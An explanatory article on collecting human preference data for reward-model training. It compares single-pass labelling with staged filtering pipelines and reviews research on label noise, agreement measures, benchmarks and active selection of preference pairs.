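# Staged pipelines for collecting human preference data: filtering effort against data volume in reward-model training

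## Preference pairs, reward models and two ways of collecting labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards the answers that people like. Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of RLHF on language models to work from 2019, in which people picked one answer out of four. By 2020 researchers had switched to pairs of answers.

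No person checks the answers during reinforcement learning. If the people who made the comparisons were careless, the reward model learns their mistakes, and the language model then learns them from the reward model. Developers with a fixed budget therefore have to decide how much to spend on collecting more comparisons and how much on checking, repeating and discarding them.

Developers rely less on human comparisons in 2026 than they once did. In mathematics, logic and competitive programming, a program can check the answer, and developers reward the model based on that check. Elsewhere, language models often judge the responses, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts among the main advances in RLHF. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many teams new to the method collect no human data and use AI feedback or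 a ready-made reward model instead. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe from September, takes all the scores in its RLHF stage from an open reward model. It also uses HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, but trains only on the prompts, not the human labels.

Developers still use human judgements where no rule can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace, plot and creativity no program can verify. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 of them came from two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and some of the rest came from language models. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

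### One pair, from annotator to training loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has preferred (the chosen answer) over the other (the rejected answer). In an example from the guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but wrongly puts the final in Munich on 13 July. The other wrongly names England but gives the correct place and date, Berlin on 14 July. The Spain answer has two mistakes and the England answer only one, but Wang and colleagues told annotators to weigh the impact of mistakes rather than count them. The Spain answer is therefore better, because the user only wanted to know the winner.

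The chosen response in a preference pair can still be a poor answer, because "chosen" only means better than the alternative. A pair of two wrong answers can be useful training data if the annotator ranked them well.

Annotators often record how strong their preference is as well. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a zero. Most reward-model training uses only the direction of the preference. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares this dataset for training, marks the first answer as chosen if the combined score is below zero and as rejected if it is above zero. When several annotators' scores average zero, the script uses the same text as both the chosen and the rejected answer. A reward model learns nothing from such a pair, because it gives identical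 texts identical scores, and Wang and colleagues leave ties out when they train reward models.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

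P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which, as Lambert derives, comes to minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that a half-trained reward model scores the Spain answer 2.0 and the England answer 1.0, which is the right order. The table shows one training step with a correct label and one with a wrong label. Each step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the label. The 0.1 is an arbitrary step size, and the calculation assumes the two scores can change independently.

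| | Correct label (Spain chosen) | Wrong label (England chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability of the label, p | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Spain's score after the step | 2.027 | 1.927 |
| England's score after the step | 0.973 | 1.073 |
| Spain's lead after the step | 1.054 | 0.854 |

The correct label widens Spain's lead by 0.054 and the wrong one narrows it by 0.146, so at this point one wrong label cancels nearly three correct ones. The ratio is e raised to the size of the lead, so with a lead of 3 it would be about 20. The loss is designed to make a large correction when a label contradicts a confident score, which is desirable if the label is right. But the formula does not distinguish a surprising correct label from a mistaken one. In a real reward model, all answers share the same weights, so a wrong label about one football question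 also shifts the scores of similar answers to other questions.

The flip rate is the probability that a label names the wrong answer as the better one. Developers usually go through the data only once, which gives some protection against flipped labels because the model has less chance to memorise individual pairs. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained a large set of reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

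### How developers test a reward model

The simplest test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. Developers hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. The held-back labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so a reward model that learns their common errors scores higher for repeating them.

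Benchmarks avoid this problem by using answers whose quality someone has checked separately. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Its makers checked every mathematics item by hand and used small programs to check whether an answer followed an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u".

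Best-of-N testing is closer to how reward models are actually used. A language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers grade only the answer with the highest score. Malik and colleagues ran this test on 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, using seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on RewardBench 2.

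Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide to results in reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, if they suited the training setup. Some of the top scorers did worse because they were built on a different family of models from the one being trained. The researchers conclude that good accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

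A reward model can score higher on a benchmark and still produce a worse language model. Wang and colleagues' reward model for multilingual data beat their English one on RM-Bench, by 82.4% to 79.9%, though the English one did better on another accuracy benchmark, JudgeBench. When they trained the same language model against each, the English reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 demanding user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The link between benchmark accuracy and later performance is weaker still for the tastes of individual users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results was 0.26 for the paper's own benchmark and 0.09 for two others. A lead of a point or two in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one way of collecting labels would lead to a better language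 model than another.

### How researchers measure agreement

Most preference pairs have no known correct label, so researchers check how reliable the labels are by having two people judge the same pairs. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which both choose the same response.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

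A kappa of 0 means annotators agree only as often as expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. Say two annotators agree on 75 pairs out of 100. If each picks the answer on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.5. If each picks the left answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

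For labels on a scale, agreement can be measured with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They calculated it after removing outlying judgements and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, so it describes the finished dataset and overstates the annotators' agreement on everything they labelled.

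High agreement can also hide a shared error. If both annotators favor longer answers, they will agree even when the shorter answer is better. Lambert lists length as a known bias in preference data, along with formatting, flattery of the user and the opening words of an answer.

### Single-pass labelling and the staged pipeline

In single-pass labelling, one person judges each pair once, and nearly all the judgements go into training. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF roughly this way, with crowdworkers choosing between two answers as they chatted with a model. A staged pipeline splits collection into several steps and filters the material at some or all of them, so only part of it reaches training.

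| | Single-pass labelling | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Used largely as they come in | Sampled or filtered for topic, difficulty and safety |
| Answers | A model writes two, and the pair goes straight to an annotator | A filter may first drop pairs that are unsafe, too easy or too alike |
| Labels | One judgement by one person | Often several judgements per pair, sometimes with a model doing part of the labelling |
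| Discarded data | Little, mostly unusable items | Often a large share, both before and after labelling |

A pre-label filter removes prompts or pairs before any person judges them, and a post-label filter removes labels or pairs afterwards. A stage's yield is the share of items that pass it. Yields multiply, so if half the prompts pass a pre-label filter and 70% of the labelled pairs pass a post-label filter, 35% of the original material is left.

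Single-pass labelling also has quality control, mostly in the choice and training of annotators before labelling starts. Buyers of preference data write long instructions that cover corner cases, and Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with the first weeks set aside for calibration. Some projects also test annotators before accepting them. For HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset, candidates took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

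Staged pipelines usually put more labelling effort into each pair. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for coding questions. Three to five people judged each pair, and the three judgements that agreed best were kept. The 40,476 released pairs rest on more than 121,000 judgements, not counting those discarded. With the same effort, a single pass with one judgement per pair would have labelled at least three times as many pairs.

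The effort wasted on a discarded item depends on the stage at which it is removed. Rejecting a prompt with a model at the start wastes a little computing time, while filtering out a pair after labeling wastes the work of everyone who judged it.

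## A four-stage pipeline followed from prompt to training pair

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, divide the collection of preference pairs into four steps: collecting prompts, generating answers, filtering the answers, and having people label those that remain. The researchers, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and Renmin University of China, released a first version in June 2024. Roughly a fifth of their material remained at the end. They also trained reward models on the data from before and after the human step, which gives some idea of what the labeling achieved.

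### From prompts to reviewed pairs

The prompt filter keeps questions on which the language model in training still has something to learn. For each prompt, the team takes one answer from that model and one from GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. A proxy reward model, meaning an existing reward model that stands in for the one yet to be built, scores both answers. The prompt passes if

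r(GPT-4's answer) − r(trained model's answer) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. As an invented example, take τ = 1. If the proxy scores GPT-4's explanation of a tax rule 2.4 and the trained model's explanation 0.9, the gap is 1.5 and the prompt stays. If both models translate a greeting well and score 2.1 and 2.0, the prompt goes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people would prefer GPT-4's answer.

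The filter's accuracy depends on the proxy's. If the proxy overrates long answers, prompts will pass when GPT-4 wrote the longer answer. The filter also removes every prompt on which the trained model already beats GPT-4, although the finished reward model will have to score answers to such prompts too. These problems probably did little damage here, because the filter dropped only about 10% of the prompts. On the other 90%, the proxy scored GPT-4 higher by the required margin.

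Several strong models then answer each remaining prompt. Different models make different mistakes and write in different styles, so their answers vary more than repeated answers from a single model would. This step discards nothing, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Three answers to a prompt can form three pairs, while six can form fifteen.

In the next stage, response filtering, GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 5, and the team drops pairs whose scores are equal or extremely different. Equal scores give no sign of which answer is better. Labels on extremely different pairs add little because the reward model would usually rank those answers correctly anyway. Under the training loss, once a reward model puts the better answer 4 points ahead, a correct label changes its scores about 15 times less than it would with a lead of 1.

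The response filter removed nearly 60% of the pairs. Ties may well explain most of that, since strong models often write answers of similar quality and a five-point scale is coarse. If three quarters of the answers scored 4 and the rest were split evenly between 3 and 5, ties alone would remove 59% of the pairs. Some of those pairs would differ in ways that a person could see but GPT-4's whole-number scores would not show.

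GPT-4 also could not be relied on to rank the remaining pairs as people would. In *AlignBench*, a test of language models in Chinese, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) found that, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 put two answers in the same order as people did about 75% of the time, even with a reference answer to grade against. People also disagree with one another, so not all of the disagreements were GPT-4's mistakes.

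Human review is the last step. In the experiment that Hu and colleagues report, about 54,000 pairs went into it and about 30,000 came out, a loss of 44%, which is high for pairs that had already passed two filters. If reviewers disagreed with GPT-4's ordering at the rate that Liu and colleagues found, and threw out every pair they disagreed on, those disagreements would explain a little over half of the loss. The other discarded pairs may have been too close to call or too poor to use.

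### How much labour the funnel saves

A series of filters like this forms a data funnel, in which each stage passes on less data than it receives. The table starts with 1,000 candidate pairs, then works backwards from the 30,000 pairs in the experiment. In the table, a dropped prompt counts as the pairs it would have produced.

| Stage | Share lost | Left of 1,000 candidates | Scaled to the experiment |
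|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | – | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| After the prompt filter | about 10% | 900 | 135,000 |
| After the response filter | nearly 60% | 360 | 54,000 |
| After human review | 44% | 200 | 30,000 |

The response filter removed nearly 60% of the pairs. If that means 58% to 60%, people would have had to review about 129,000 to 135,000 pairs without the filter, instead of 54,000. It therefore saved about 75,000 to 81,000 reviews, or more than 6,000 hours of work at an assumed five minutes each, in exchange for the cost of having GPT-4 grade the answers.

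Whether the filter reduced the number of reviews per usable pair depends on how many of the dropped pairs were usable. If none were, reviewers without the filter would have had to go through 135,000 pairs to find the same 30,000 good ones, or 4.5 reviews for each usable pair, and the filter cut this to 1.8. If people would instead have kept the dropped pairs at the same 56% rate as the others, reviewing everything would have produced 75,000 usable pairs, also at 1.8 reviews each. In that case the filter made the dataset smaller without reducing the reviews needed per usable pair.

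The truth is probably between these two possibilities. Pairs with equal scores are likely to include many that people can't separate either. Pairs with extreme scores should be quick to judge, and reviewers would probably have kept most of them, but the reward model would have learned little from them. Having people label a few hundred of the discarded pairs would test this with little effort.

About 24,000 of the 54,000 reviews were of pairs that did not go into training. Hu and colleagues claim that their framework reduces reliance on human labour. It does compared with reviewing every candidate, but each surviving pair took almost twice as much human work as it would have with single-pass labelling. They also admit that the process is slow.

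### Accuracy before and after human review

For the experiment, Hu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, with 13 billion and 65 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the roughly 54,000 pairs from before human review, where GPT-4's scores decided which answer was the chosen one, and once on the roughly 30,000 pairs from after it. They then measured pairwise accuracy on four older sets of human preferences:

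- the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which is based on votes for Reddit comments
- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries
- OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, where a model answered questions with the help of web searches

| Reward model | Average accuracy, 54,000 pairs before review | Average accuracy, 30,000 pairs after review | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 67.5% | 68.3% | 0.8 points |
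| 65 billion parameters | 70.4% | 71.4% | 1.0 point |

Models trained on the smaller, human-reviewed dataset scored higher at both model sizes. Using the larger model made about three times as much difference as using the reviewed data, adding 2.9 points with the unreviewed data and 3.1 with the reviewed data. A developer who could afford only the larger model or the human review would have done better on these tests with the larger model.

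On WebGPT, the larger model's accuracy fell after human review, so if the average gives each test set equal weight, the other three must have risen by more than 1.3 points on average. Such mixed effects are common when developers change how they filter data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tested two versions of Zephyr, a small open model, that differed only in how its developers had filtered the same preference dataset. One version scored 13 points higher on safety and almost 4 points lower on ordinary chat.

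Hu and colleagues give no error bars, but the sizes of the test sets allow a rough estimate. RewardBench includes versions of three of the four sets, with 6,192 pairs from Anthropic, 1,741 from SHP and 9,000 summary comparisons. For a reward model with 68% accuracy, the sampling standard errors on these sets are about 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5 percentage points. If the WebGPT set was about as large as the SHP one, the standard error of the four-set average is about 0.44 points.

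Both reward models of a given size were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison between them is more precise than this suggests. The difference depends only on the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37 points, and both gains are more than twice that, which would usually count as statistically significant. If they make up 30%, the standard error rises to 0.52, and neither gain reaches twice that.

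These estimates leave out the variation between training runs. Retraining the same reward model on the same pairs in a different order would produce slightly different scores, so a one-point gain could be partly luck. The agreement between the two model sizes offers some reassurance, but less than two separate experiments would, because both sizes used the same training pairs and tests.

The true gain could have been larger if some test labels were wrong. Lambert and colleagues write that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on such test sets to between 60% and 70%. The larger model's average was already slightly above that range, so it had little room to improve. Wrong labels also shrink the measured gain, because a reward model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong at random, a true gain of one point would be measured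 as only 0.6.

### What the comparison leaves open

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear because human review changed two things. It removed about 24,000 pairs and replaced GPT-4's judgement with a human's on the rest. The improvement could come from better labels, the removal of confusing pairs, or both. Losing so much data may also have reduced the gain.

More training runs could separate these effects. The first two rows of the table are the datasets that Hu and colleagues compared, and the other rows are datasets that would have to be added.

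| Training data | Human judgements needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 54,000 filtered pairs with GPT-4's labels | none | Starting point |
| 30,000 reviewed pairs with human labels | 54,000 | Result of the full pipeline |
| The same 30,000 pairs with GPT-4's labels | 54,000, to select the pairs | Separates the choice of pairs from the change of labels |
| 30,000 random pairs from the 54,000, with GPT-4's labels | none | Measures the cost of having fewer pairs |
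| 54,000 unfiltered pairs, each with one human label | 54,000 | Compares the pipeline with single-pass labelling at equal human effort |

The reviewed data produced a one-point gain with 44% fewer pairs, so if more pairs normally help, the published comparison understates the benefit of human review per pair. However, the comparison favours human review in that it does not account for labour. The reviewed dataset needed about 54,000 human judgements for about one point of accuracy, while the unreviewed one needed none. The experiment did not test whether people would have achieved more by labelling 54,000 unfiltered pairs once each.

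The experiment also doesn't show whether the automatic prompt and response filters helped, because both datasets had already passed through them. It tests only the last step, even though Hu and colleagues present it as evidence for the whole framework. The prompt filter may have improved the data, or it may have discarded 10% of the prompts without any benefit. The same is true of the response filter, which discarded far more.

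The team presented a revised version at a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they renamed the first step from "prompt generation" to "prompt collection" but mentioned no new experiment. The evidence they describe still comes from data collected at different stages of the pipeline.

### The best-of-N test

Hu and colleagues also tested their reward models by best-of-N selection on AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese queries in eight categories, including mathematics, writing and role play. They conclude from all their experiments that the framework is effective.

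In AlignBench's standard procedure, GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 draft the references, which people then checked and corrected, because annotators in an early trial found it too hard to write them from scratch. To filter the candidate queries, the team had three models answer them and GPT-4 score the answers, then discarded the half of the queries with the highest average scores as too easy.

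GPT-4 is used at nearly every stage of the process. It supplies the standard for the prompt filter and the scores for the response filter, and it normally grades the results on AlignBench. Wang and colleagues object to a similar use of GPT-4 in RewardBench, where it decided which answer was correct for some of the hardest chat prompts. They argue that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the same bias would help the unreviewed data, which GPT-4 labelled, so a win for the human-reviewed data under such a grader would be more convincing. But both datasets passed through GPT-4's filters, so the comparison is a poor test of whether GPT-4 chose good prompts and pairs.

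AlignBench has 683 queries, so small differences in score mean little. Assuming scores vary across queries with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, two reward models' average scores would have to differ by more than about a quarter of a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models query by query would lower that threshold somewhat.

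There is also a mistake in how Hu and colleagues describe the gains from best-of-N. They cite the formula

log(N) − (N − 1)/N

as a measure of them. As *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains, the expression is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual ones. The true divergence can be smaller. For N = 16 the formula gives 1.84, and for N = 64 it gives 3.17. Nothing in it depends on the reward model. A reward model that always picked the worst of 16 answers would get the same 1.84 as one that always picked the best, so only the grades of the selected answers can show whether human review helped.

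### How the results have aged

The models and scores in this experiment date from 2024, and even then the older preference sets were a coarse measure of reward models. Lambert and colleagues gave their group of older sets only half the weight of the other sections in RewardBench's overall score, citing noise and poorly defined tasks. Two of the reward models they tested scored about the same on the older sets, 75.3% for one based on the Mistral 7B language model and 74.3% for ArmoRM. But on reasoning, where the reward model had to tell correct code and mathematics from flawed versions, the Mistral-based model scored 77.0% and ArmoRM 97.3%. So even if Hu and colleagues' human review had greatly improved their models' ability to spot errors in code, the four averages might barely have shown it.

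RewardBench has since also become outdated. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues called it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, some of which had scored above 95%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a paper from September, uses RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks. One of them, PPE, has 16,038 human preference pairs, more than enough to detect a one-point difference between two reward models that agree on most pairs. Another, RM-Bench, compares three good answers with three bad ones for each prompt and varies their length and formatting to check that a reward model responds to the content.

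The loss rates are also out of date, because they depend on the models in the pipeline. The prompt filter dropped few prompts because GPT-4 was usually well ahead of the model in training. If the two were equally good, with the gaps between their scores spread evenly around zero, any positive threshold would remove more than half of the prompts. A developer who copied the filter today would have to choose a stronger reference model or lose many more prompts at the first step.

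## Choosing prompts and response pairs before people see them

A pair that a filter drops before anyone reads it uses only machine time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about the user, generated 100 candidate pairs for each participant and had a language model pick the 15 with the most substantial differences. The whole task took about half an hour at $14 an hour, so each participant spent at most two minutes on a pair. At that rate, judging all 100 pairs would have taken more than three hours.

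Some methods for shrinking preference datasets save no human labour. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains on only 5% of HH-RLHF, but selects it using word frequencies in the chosen and rejected answers, so people must already have labelled the whole dataset. Together with a change to the training loss, this selection shortened training and improved the resulting models. A filter applied before labelling can use only the prompt, the answers and any scores that a model gives them. It can use the size of the gap between two scores, but it can't check whether people would agree with the order.

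### Small gaps or large gaps

Hu and colleagues dropped pairs at both ends, those with equal scores and those with very different ones. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, argue for labelling the pairs with the smallest gaps. They worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still yields a score for each answer, up to a constant factor:

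implicit score = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is the version from before preference training, so an answer scores high if that training has made it more likely. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers, which can form 28 pairs, and labelled the pair with the smallest score gap, the pair with the largest gap or a random pair. Training on the small-gap pairs worked best, and training on the large-gap pairs worked worse than training on random pairs. The implicit scores ordered 55% of the small-gap pairs and 63% of the large-gap pairs correctly, so the small-gap labels corrected the model more often.

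The experiment took its labels from PairRM, an existing reward model, and treated them as correct, so the flip rate was zero by definition, however close the answers were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how much harder some pairs are for people to judge. Their result shows that close pairs are more useful than distant ones if the labels are right.

They also recommend spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds, since a better model after round one writes better answers for round two. The evidence for this is thin. With three rounds and the same total budget, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 was as follows:

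| Budget over the three rounds | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The constant budget scored slightly higher with PairRM as the judge, and the decreasing budget scored slightly higher with GPT-4. The test has 805 prompts, so the decreasing budget's lead over the constant one with GPT-4 is about three prompts. Even the difference between the increasing and decreasing budgets is only about 12 prompts.

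Other researchers prefer large gaps. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to a pair if any one of several scoring methods finds only a small gap. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) tested both approaches by training on 40% of an existing dataset. The best results came from a combined measure that favours pairs with a large gap under a separate reward model and a small gap under the language model being trained. This suggests that the two groups of researchers are partly describing different gaps. A large gap under a good reward model makes the label likely to be right, and a small gap under the model being trained means that it can still learn from the pair.

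The combined rule suits DPO better than reward-model training. If an existing reward model clearly separates two answers, a human label will mostly confirm what developers could have learned from that model. The small-gap rule has some appeal for reward models too, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) applies it to both kinds of training.

The gap between two answers' scores also doesn't measure how good the answers are. Two poor answers scoring 1.0 and 1.2 have the same gap as two excellent ones scoring 4.0 and 4.2. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) therefore sorts data by both the average score and how much the scores vary. The distinction matters more as the language model improves, because the reward model then mostly compares good answers.

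### Near-ties and uncertain pairs

A small predicted gap can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that the scoring model's estimate is too uncertain to rank them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) separates these cases by putting a confidence interval around each predicted gap. Suppose one pair's interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 and another's runs from −0.3 to 0.5. The first interval is much wider, but it lies above zero, so the better answer is already clear. A label on the second pair is more useful because its interval includes zero.

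Active selection, which chooses each new pair according to what the model has learned so far, can waste labels on near-ties. The width of a confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so ordering a pair with a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels as ordering one with a gap of 1. Active selection would keep requesting labels for an exact tie forever, and Zhao and Jun's theory assumes no exact ties.

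Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measure uncertainty by adding 100 small networks to the reward model and checking how much their predictions of the preferred answer vary. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the annotator gets the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on "positive" and "Neutral".

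With this method, fewer than 20,000 labels gave results as good as 200,000 labels collected in one batch on the original model's responses. Besides choosing pairs, the method updated the language model and reward model after every 64 labels, and a version that did this with randomly chosen pairs also beat the one-batch method. The labels came from a simulated annotator based on a large reward model. Its mistakes on close pairs followed exactly the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which real annotators may not follow.

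Variety matters as well as uncertainty. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from a standard result about how much a comparison reveals about a reward model's weights. With a single feature it reads:

information = p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. The first factor is largest when p is 0.5, but two identical answers have no difference in features and therefore teach nothing. If the feature has a weight of 1, so that its difference equals the score gap, the information is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 around a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. This supports dropping both extremes. With many features, the method also avoids pairs that repeat what other pairs in the batch already cover. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models, and the two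 rules built on this idea performed best and most consistently. Reward models again supplied the labels.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had no consistent benefit over random choice when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO. Active selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The delay matters more when an AI judge labels pairs in seconds, as in their experiments, than when people need minutes for each pair.

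Their result provides little evidence for or against small-gap selection, because their method chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable and then took the pairs with the largest implicit gaps. Yang and colleagues had found that choosing such large-gap pairs was worse than choosing at random. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In one safety setting, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with huge variation between runs, while active selection did not lower them.

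Tests with real people are rarer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on crowdsourced labels for simulated control tasks, and none of the methods did better than the same method with random selection. All of them learned poorly from those labels, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it is a reason for caution about gains measured with simulated annotators.

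### Very difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a model to learn from. They split a labelled dataset in half, trained models on each half and measured the loss on the other. They counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. Dropping the hardest half of one dataset raised the win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 12.5% to 28.9%, and of a model based on Llama 3 8B from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of the gain may come from longer answers, which the method tends to favour. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

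This and the small-gap rule use different measures, so they don't conflict. A pair with a gap of zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss is higher only when the label contradicts the model's ranking, so the hardest pairs are those where the two disagree, and developers can't identify these before labelling.

Many of those labels could be wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40%, which did not help, and concluded that label errors were not the main cause. This is weak evidence, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would still leave half wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by how strongly reward models favoured the chosen answer. Most labels in the lowest tenth appeared to be wrong, while pairs 30% to 40% from the bottom were close to ties. If Gao and colleagues' data looked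 similar, reversing the hardest 40% would have corrected most labels in the lowest tenth but made some correct labels wrong among the near-ties.

Before collecting labels, a developer could have a model predict which prompts are too hard for the reward model and filter them out. But the published gains come from a measure that needs the labels, so they offer limited guidance for this kind of filter.

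### Pairs built from the best of N answers

Developers can also make pairs by best-of-N construction, in which a language model writes N answers and a judge selects the best as the "chosen" answer. The "rejected" answer is either the worst of the N or a random one from the rest. With N = 2, this is ordinary pairwise labelling.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out how N affects what a reward model learns. In their simplest case, the rejected answer is an independent random draw. Let F be the share of the language model's answers that a given answer equals or beats. If no single answer is very likely, a reward model with unlimited data learns a score gap of about

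(N − 1) × log(F(better answer) / F(worse answer))

For answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 with N = 2, 1.2 with N = 4 and 6.1 with N = 16. Wider gaps are easier to learn from few labels because only a larger error would reverse the order. But as N grows, the chosen answers all come from the top of the range, and comparisons between middling answers become rare. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when generating answers is the bottleneck.

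In a test with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labels from a reward model, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 answers generated per pair gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger dataset needed half as many generated answers, 16,384 instead of 32,768.

The advice for scarce labels counts each finished pair as one label, which understates the work if people choose the answers. Finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. Pukdee and colleagues write that it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the N = 2 dataset with the same accuracy. Even if annotators looked at all 16 answers at once, they would read twice as many answers in total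 as for the N = 2 dataset. For long texts, best-of-N probably saves human effort only if a model picks the finalists or developers also train on the tournament's other comparisons.

The mix of candidate answers also affects accuracy. On a safety dataset, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues added low-scoring answers to the pool and fell when they added high-scoring ones. Mediocre answers help here because they lie between the harmful and the acceptable ones, and the learned gap between two answers is wider when a larger share of the pool lies between them.

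### Why close pairs are informative and unreliable

People make more mistakes on close pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a comparison of summaries in which researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were similar in quality.

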